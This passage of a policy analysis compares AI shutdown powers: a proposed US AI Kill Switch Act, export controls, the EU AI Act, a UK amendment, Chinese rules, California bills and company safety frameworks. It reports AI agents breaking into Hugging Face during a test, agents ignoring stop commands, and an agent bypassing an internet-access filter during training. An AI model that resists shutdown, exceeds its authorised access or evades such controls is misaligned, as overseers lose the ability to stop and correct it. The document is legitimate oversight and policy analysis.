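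The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, is harder to classify. OpenAI said it happened during an internal evaluation of hacking ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and on that description the testing exclusion applies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds a second obstacle: the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. This obstacle looks weaker, because Roll Call describes the agent as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and the unreleased model, and because the bill makes third-party availability a condition for covering a company but defines the technology only by computing cost.

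There is also a decent argument that the testing exclusion does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent inside another company's production systems has left that environment. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

Even if the break-in counts as happening outside a test, the bill covers it only if it matches one of the four kinds of incident. Loss of control is the closest fit, but it requires an unintended goal, and according to both METR and Lieu, the agents were trying to do well on the test. If OpenAI set that goal and the agents chose criminal means to reach it, Lieu's own account makes the break-in harder to bring under his bill. A court might well reject such a narrow reading, since the bill's examples of loss of control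 include altering safety restrictions without authorisation, whatever the purpose. The definition would be clearer if it referred to unauthorised actions as well as unintended goals.

Suppose instead that a customer's deployed agent blocks a stop command and keeps working, but harms nobody. This is a covered incident if the model is expensive enough, because sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction counts at any level of harm. It is less certain whether an agent "interferes" when it merely ignores the command and carries on, as most of the non-compliant agents in *ShutdownMod*'s benchmark trials did. If ignoring a command counts, then at the 1.4% rate from the paper's recorded developer sessions, 10,000 stop commands would produce 140 incidents to report, most of them trivial. Otherwise, an agent could keep running for hours without triggering a report. The developer's duty to report also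 begins only when it becomes aware of the incident, and a customer who kills the process may never tell the developer.

One of the bill's examples of loss of control is a model obtaining its own weights without permission, even if it doesn't copy them anywhere or cause any damage. The Secretary could act at that point, while the weights may still be on the developer's machines, which is much better than waiting for a second copy to appear elsewhere. The event wouldn't meet the definition if it happened during a structured test. The requirement of an unintended goal could also cause trouble, for example if an agent assigned to back up a server copied the weights along with everything else.

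### An incident that has happened, or the risk of one

The emergency order applies only after an incident has occurred. The graduated framework would apply earlier, when there is evidence of "a credible risk" of an incident, but it is part of the rules on what companies must be able to do. It doesn't give the Secretary a separate power to order a shutdown because of what a model might do.

Some of the bill's supporters describe a stronger power than the bill gives. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' press release that it lets the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Lieu writes of orders against a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The gap between these descriptions and the bill is smaller than it looks, because three of the four kinds of incident require no deaths or damage, and an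 agent hiding its actions from a monitor may well be an early sign of something worse. But a danger that researchers have only predicted or found in a test would not be enough for an order.

Commerce issued the June directive, for example, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call. Such a weakness is hard to fit into any of the four categories before anyone has exploited it. The sponsors' press release says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the June controls, but it is doubtful that either would have allowed the Secretary to issue an order. The bill would leave the export controls in place, so Commerce could still use the same blunt measure.

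Drafters could fix this by allowing an order when there is a credible risk, perhaps limited to the mildest measures and a few days. They would then have to trust the Secretary's judgement about events that haven't happened, with a company's main product at stake. Critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute find even the present version too trusting. He told Reason that it is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

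### The fines against a day's revenue

A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million for each day of the violation, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the emergency provisions, which include the duty to obey an order. Because these maximums are fixed, they would burden a small company more than a large one.

The largest developers' revenue is known only from unconfirmed reports. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), relied on a single source. A September report in Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed ones. Dividing the yearly figures by 365 gives a rough comparison:

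| Company | Revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share | $20 million fine as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that just meets the $500 million test | $1.4 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| Anthropic (unconfirmed) | $178 million | 1.1% | 11% |
| OpenAI (unconfirmed) | $192 million | 1.0% | 10% |

Defying an order would ruin the smallest company under the bill, but for the largest, paying the fine could cost less than obeying. If an order shut down a model that brought in half of OpenAI's reported revenue, complying would cost the company about $96 million a day in sales, nearly five times the maximum fine. Defiance would save less than that, because shutting down the model would also reduce operating costs, and some customers would switch to another of the company's models.

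Besides imposing a fine, the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which could presumably include a court order to comply, and few executives would defy a judge for business reasons. But a lawsuit takes time, and so does the fine, because the Secretary must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A penalty set as a share of revenue would deter large and small companies more evenly.

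### Congress and the President

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 18 November, House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking position, by acclamation. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January, but Lieu doesn't want to wait until then. He told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the end of the present Congress on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill expires and he has to introduce it again.

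A vote before then looks unlikely. AP reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in final AI legislation, and that the kill switch was one of several under discussion. In September, the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill from Republican John Kennedy. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws on AI. Lieu would accept federal rules as a minimum for the states, but not as a maximum. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on transparency and audits, would bar states from adding new obligations in those areas.

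President Trump has supported being able to stop an AI system but has shown little enthusiasm for laws about it. In April he told Fox Business that there "should be" government oversight that included an emergency kill switch, but he didn't explain who would control it, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026). Axios quotes him as saying that "we always have something to stop them". By 14 September he was writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things, according to AP's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026).

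These remarks are compatible if Trump wants the power to stop a model but sees no need for Congress to define it. The June directive suggests that he has some of that power now. On this view, the AI Kill Switch Act would mainly add conditions, such as a defined incident, a report to Congress and a route to court. Those conditions are a large part of what Lieu wants. The administration is also uneasy about how such a power looks abroad. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats in July to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

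In September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that he promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. She thinks he might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few areas where the parties work together. If he vetoes the bill, its supporters would need many more Republicans like Moran to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him.

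## Shutdown powers in other laws and countries

Congress has not given anyone the power to order an AI model shut down, but in June 2026 the US government got much the same result by using a law written for another purpose. The European Union has a newer and better designed withdrawal power. The British government has rejected a proposal for an emergency switch, and China has official guidance on stopping AI and binding rules on other matters.

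### The June directive in the United States

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes, the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so an export order can apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

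The government cited national security authorities. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the company understood only that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the safeguards.

A nationality test addresses that concern poorly. A trick that gets past a model's safeguards works for Americans as well as foreigners, so the directive as written would still have let most people in the United States exploit the weakness. It would also have locked out any foreign engineers at Anthropic who could have helped fix it. Anthropic's response dealt with the danger only because it went further than the directive required.

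Export law had the advantage of speed. Anthropic acted on the day the letter arrived, and nobody had to prove that an incident had occurred. The government lifted the controls after 18 days.

Anthropic had little chance of successfully challenging the June directive in court. The Commerce Department's export controls ordinarily rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts them from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. If the directive rested on the 2018 law, Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim, but its realistic option was to persuade the department.

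The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If companies adopt such controls, though, the next such order would leave the model available to anyone who misuses it from an American account. A law written for shutdowns could have let officials block everyone's access until Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, which is presumably what they wanted.

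### The European Union's stop button and its power of withdrawal

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires something very like a red button for shutting a system down, and Article 93 lets the European Commission have a model taken off the market. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that EU law relies on continuous testing and monitoring and does not mention a red button. This fairly describes Article 55, which sets out the duties of companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk, but not the Act as a whole.

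Article 14 concerns high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. This includes enabling the person in charge to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The safe state is important for a system that helps to run a power grid, where an abrupt halt could do more harm than the fault. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

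This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed it (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not normally cover the software firm's coding agent, because fixing bugs is not a listed use, though a bank that used the same model to decide who gets a loan would need the button.

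Article 93 is the closer parallel to an American shutdown order. It covers general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act this is a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, equal to 105 days of the highest daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act.

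The Commission would normally approach such a decision in stages, which could easily take months. It can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. Unless the matter is too urgent, the Commission must give the developer at least ten working days to respond before taking any measure.

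The Commission could also move much faster than that. The Act requires an evaluation, and a serious concern about systemic risk, before the Commission can demand mitigation measures. A restriction or withdrawal has no such condition and need only be necessary and appropriate. Officials who invoked urgency could therefore try to act within days, without waiting for anyone to be hurt, and justify the decision afterwards. The developer could presumably challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months, but the measure would stay in force meanwhile unless the judges suspended it. It is unclear how willing the Commission would be to do this. It does not appear to have used the power publicly by early December, four months after acquiring it.

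A withdrawal would cover only the European market, which is a weakness if the model attacks computers everywhere. But a withdrawal is much easier to carry out than the June directive, because companies can usually tell which country a customer is in but often can't tell the customer's nationality.

Critics say rules like these already reduce Europeans' access to new models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The British figure weakens the critics' argument somewhat. The UK had no comparable law on frontier models, so something other than the AI Act must explain a good part of the EU delays too.

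### New Clause 12 and the British government's refusal

In Britain, the proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates the country's only cross-sector cyber security law. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, drafted it with the campaign group ControlAI, which describes the work in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment's eleven other sponsors included two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The full text is in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026).

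New Clause 12 would not by itself have let a minister switch anything off. It would have allowed the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that the security or operation of one or more relevant network and information systems was compromised
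- that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously
- that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

This test requires that something has already gone wrong, but the catastrophe itself need only be reasonably likely. That is a sensible threshold. A minister could act while an AI-driven attack on hospitals was spreading, before anyone had died, but could not act on a laboratory result alone.

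The clause is also unusually practical about what happens before and after an order. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure channel open to the Secretary of State, and hold regular emergency exercises to check that they could receive a direction safely and carry it out. Failing to do these things would have been a criminal offence. Before reopening after a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat. The Secretary of State would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

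The clause lets an operator apply to the High Court only over the enforcement powers, such as closing premises, which ministers could use if they believed the operator was breaking the rules or about to. The court could cancel or vary the requirements or order compensation. An operator that obeyed a shutdown direction would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. This gives an operator that resists a clearer route to compensation than one that complies, which can't have been the intention.

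The clause also does not require ministers to choose the narrower kind of shutdown when it would be enough. In the Commons debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel quoted the government's own view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Closing one would take down many services unrelated to the emergency.

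The Commons never voted on New Clause 12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, and the clause is not among them. The government defeated all three. The bill then passed its third reading without a formal vote and went to the House of Lords.

Some MPs in that debate were more worried about switches controlled from abroad. One said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked how the government would protect its digital plans from foreign decisions, citing the American order on Fable 5, issued four days earlier. New Clause 12 would not have given British ministers the power to reverse that order.

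In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea by tabling an amendment for an emergency shutdown power, which he called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected it on 11 September. A government spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

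That is a good reply to anyone who expects a British switch to stop an attack launched from servers in another country, but a weaker one to New Clause 12, which dealt with systems that British data centres use or deploy. If one of those systems were disrupting the power supply, there would still be good reason to shut it down, even if the same model were also available in Texas.

Ministers have not ruled out every power of this kind. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The bill also provides for national security directions to the companies it regulates. In committee in February, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick moved an amendment that would let such a direction require a company to remove, disable or modify hardware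 or software (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). A direction to disable a compromised AI system would be of little use if no one had the technical capability to do it, and a submission on the bill on UK Parliament's website criticises it for not requiring anyone to have that capability.

On 19 October, the government proposed a new clause about AI and cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help establish how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith reads it much more broadly, as a discretionary power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She objects that it came so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it. As she describes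 it, the clause would give ministers much better information about a dangerous model but no express power to stop it.

### China's guidance and its binding rules

Chinese official documents state the principle of human override more plainly than any of these laws, but mostly in non-binding texts. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued in 2021 by an expert committee under the science ministry, state that people have the right to halt an AI system at any time. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in 2024 by the national cyber security standards committee, advises users in critical sectors not to rely entirely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A second version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control to its principles. Neither document sets its own penalties.

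China's binding rules mainly concern content. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company that discovers illegal content must stop its system from generating and transmitting it, and must restrict or suspend users who use the service to break the law. Regulators can warn a company that violates the measures and order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service.

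That last power is effectively a shutdown order, though it was meant for forbidden text and images rather than agents that break into computers. It probably applies more broadly than intended. An agent that hacked another company would very likely put its operator in breach of China's cyber security law, which has its own penalties.

Technical standards fall somewhere between guidance and law. China's national standard on basic security for generative AI services, published in 2025, is marked "GB/T", which means it is voluntary. But a company must register a chatbot with the authorities to offer it to the public, and regulators have used an earlier version of the same requirements to decide whether to approve a service. In practice, such a company has little choice but to follow the standard.

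### How the four compare

| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control directive (used in June 2026) | National security concern; no incident needed | Commerce Department | Same day | Very limited, if it rests on the 2018 export law |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (available since August 2026) | Restriction is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Probably months; possibly days if urgent | EU courts |
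| UK New Clause 12 (never put to a vote) | AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | No waiting period, once regulations exist | High Court after enforcement action; otherwise judicial review |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures (in force) | Serious or uncorrected breach of the rules | Internet regulator and other authorities | No deadline set | Ordinary administrative review and courts |

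The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government act about as quickly as it did in June, but would give the company a much stronger right to challenge the order. It would require more proof than the European power does, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to find that an incident had happened. An American company that dislikes the bill might still prefer it to the export law that officials can use today.

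None of the four deals well with agents that escape from a developer's internal test, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue over escaped agents just as they could under the American bill's testing exclusion. New Clause 12 covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, and China's measures cover services offered to the public. Only the export directive plainly applied inside the developer's offices, and it would have left American staff free to keep the test running.

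## The view that companies should hold the switch and outsiders should test it

Under each of those laws, an official decides whether to stop a model, but the developer's engineers usually know more about which clouds are serving it, what its agents are doing and which customers would struggle without it. They can therefore often choose a narrower measure than an official would. They can also act immediately, as Anthropic did in June, without the finding and consultations that the AI Kill Switch Act would require of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

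Some lawmakers therefore want to require only that developers be able to shut down their models, preferably with proof from an outsider that the switch works. The company would decide whether and when to use it.

There is also a commercial argument for this view. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". Beall was endorsing Lieu's bill, but his point arguably fits this view better, because the government has less need for its own shutdown switch if customers reward developers for having control.

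A company could pass every test and still decline to use the switch, because a drill costs little, while a real shutdown of a leading model could cost its developer tens of millions of dollars a day. Outsiders can check the engineering in advance, but the only way to check whether a company would use the switch is to look at what companies have done so far.

### Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act

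On 16 September 2026, Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. He told colleagues that any advanced AI model sold in the United States has "got to have a kill switch", according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the switches as ways to slow down or halt a company's own agents.

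Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the mandate was too open-ended and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could further delay action. He conceded that his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", as The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports.

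One objection was enough, so the episode doesn't show how many senators oppose the idea. The day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of the chamber's AI bills to move. Rep. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, has a House version. Both bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January.

As Kennedy describes it, the duty to have a switch depends on selling a model, so it might not have applied to the test behind the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. Without a standard for what counts as a working switch, a company could also meet the requirement with a script that nobody has ever run. Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would partly address this by having the government publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting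 down a model.

### The duty that California dropped

California's legislature had already passed a more complete version of the idea. The state's rules matter well beyond its borders because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training began, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as quoted in CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant ending the training run and stopping every copy of the model, or of a model derived from it, that the developer controlled. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety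 regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026) notes the limit to models that companies directly control. Because of that limit, developers did not have to recall published weights, which would have been impossible.

Under the California bill, the company would have held the shutdown switch while outsiders checked its compliance. According to the Legislature's digest of the bill, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and give the Attorney General the unredacted report on request. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the developers.

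Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He worried that it would stifle innovation and objected that it exempted smaller models that could also be dangerous. Neither reason is really an argument against a switch, and the second would support requiring switches for more models. A California State Assembly (2025) analysis quotes his veto message as agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait".

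Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which dropped the first bill's shutdown duty, compulsory audit and new agency. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes the law's requirements as largely about public reporting. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets companies and the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025).

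*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows government to check it. That is a reasonable way to learn if companies provide the evidence. But SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss-of-control incident.

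### Newsom's order and the November report

Newsom returned to the switch on 18 September 2026, two days after Paul blocked Kennedy's bill. His order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to consult national experts and report on at least four possible changes to the law:

- independent verification organisations working on site at large developers, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
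- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organisation checking on an ongoing basis that it works
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents, to cover loss of control of the kind recently reported

The order did not itself require anyone to install a switch. Four experts advised on the answer: Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Rob Reich of Stanford, who had advised the federal AI Safety Institute; and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins. Hadfield has long argued that government should license private bodies to regulate AI companies, an idea similar to California's new verification organisations.

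Newsom had asked about a switch that companies hold and outsiders test. The report he released on 18 November recommends one, but also recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends limits on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would still have the first chance to act.

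| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down | Required before training | Not required | Required, with a demonstration |
| State power to order a shutdown | None without a court | None | Yes, in an emergency |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Throughout training, development and deployment |
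| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 48 hours for critical incidents |

The experts studied a company-held switch and conceded that the state needed a reserve power as well. That power helps when a company won't act. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, describes it as also covering a company that can't act, but an order adds little if the developer has already tried everything.

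Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office on 4 January. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, but the state constitution then stops either house from acting on a bill for 30 days, which would run past the end of his term. The rule does not apply if three-quarters of a house's members waive it or the governor calls a special session. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", so the proposal could survive a delay.

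Finding qualified verifiers could take longer. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. His order brings the work forward, but the agency still has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to finish the groundwork for the registry. If a law requiring a verified switch took effect this winter, the state would not yet have certified any organisation to do the verification.

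Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks modelled on SB 53, and Illinois also has its own auditing law, SB 315. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, its limit on new state obligations could block California's verification rules, though a requirement only to have a shutdown switch might survive.

### What a shutdown drill would test

Newsom's order leaves the design of the test open. An obvious test, timing how long the company takes to stop a model after the verifier tells it to, would miss what went wrong in July. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to trace it to its own agents.

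A better drill would begin with a complaint. The verifier might arrange for an outside company to report strange traffic, without telling the developer's staff that it was an exercise, and time the response from that report. The result would then include the time it took to trace the traffic, find someone with authority and stop the agents. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would be especially useful for measuring how long it takes to find that person.

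The verifier would next check that the stop was complete. After the company announced that the model was off, the verifier would send requests through the developer's own service, each outside cloud and any internal test environment, and count how many were answered. It would also look for subagents still at work, sessions that could resume and tasks scheduled for later. At least one exercise should use an agent instructed to keep going, since an operator can't assume an agent will cooperate. Finally, the verifier would check whether the company could bring the model back, and whether a hospital that depended on it had a fallback while it was off.

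A full drill would cut off every customer, so companies would probably test one cloud or region at a time and rehearse the rest on paper. These tests wouldn't show whether the parts work together under pressure. Drills can expose a broken switch, but companies would run too few to show that a switch is reliable. If a company ran a full drill every month for a year and passed all twelve, its switch could still fail up to about 22% of the time, by the 5% threshold used earlier for the shutdown experiments.

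### Who pays the verifier

Under SB 1047, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, giving auditors who wanted to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. METR depends on those companies for access to their models, so the pressure would exist even without payment.

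To address this, the November report proposes that the state license verification organisations. It could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies choose their own. The companies would apparently still pay, because the report proposes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service.

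There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. The researchers instead assigned auditors to a random group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors sometimes checked their readings. The assigned auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than a company's readiness for an emergency, but the incentive problem is much the same.

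AI has far fewer qualified people to assign, and they change jobs. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, Tino Cuéllar is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, another has gone to OpenAI, and a third has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. In November, Cuéllar welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. None of this is improper, but a rule that barred verifiers from having recent ties to a developer would leave California with few people to choose from.

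### What companies have promised

The leading developers have published safety frameworks that already deal with shutdown to some extent. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 to address models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It ties this danger mainly to models that could greatly accelerate AI research. When a model reaches that level of capability, the company reviews the case that it is safe before releasing it and before using it widely inside the company. The review before internal use is valuable because the July agents did their damage without being released. But the company is reviewing its own model, and the framework gives outsiders no say in the outcome.

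The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for models at the "Critical" level of danger, the highest on its scale, both during development and before release. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for hacking ability on 1 September 2026. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers, with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The rating therefore limited the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI made this decision alone, though it may well have been the right one.

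Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once made a stronger promise, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

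The change weakens the case for letting companies decide. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead won't pause in a close race, when rushed decisions are most likely. Anthropic can fairly reply that stopping alone does little good if a less careful rival takes over its customers. But in an emergency, any company could give the same reason for keeping its best model running, even if its engineers wanted to switch it off.

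### What companies have done

The companies behaved rather better in the following months than these policies would suggest. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had dropped its pledge six months earlier, reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

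OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any other use of them that involved software tools. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had further safeguards. Within days, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

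These were expensive decisions, and the September pause came within days of an event that had hurt nobody. An official applying the AI Kill Switch Act would have struggled to justify an order so early. On this evidence, companies can indeed act sooner than government.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The proposal was part of a call to slow AI development, which the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI also backed, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. An evaluator with this access could notice escaped agents long before an annual auditor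 would. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and California's proposal for on-site verifiers would remove that choice.

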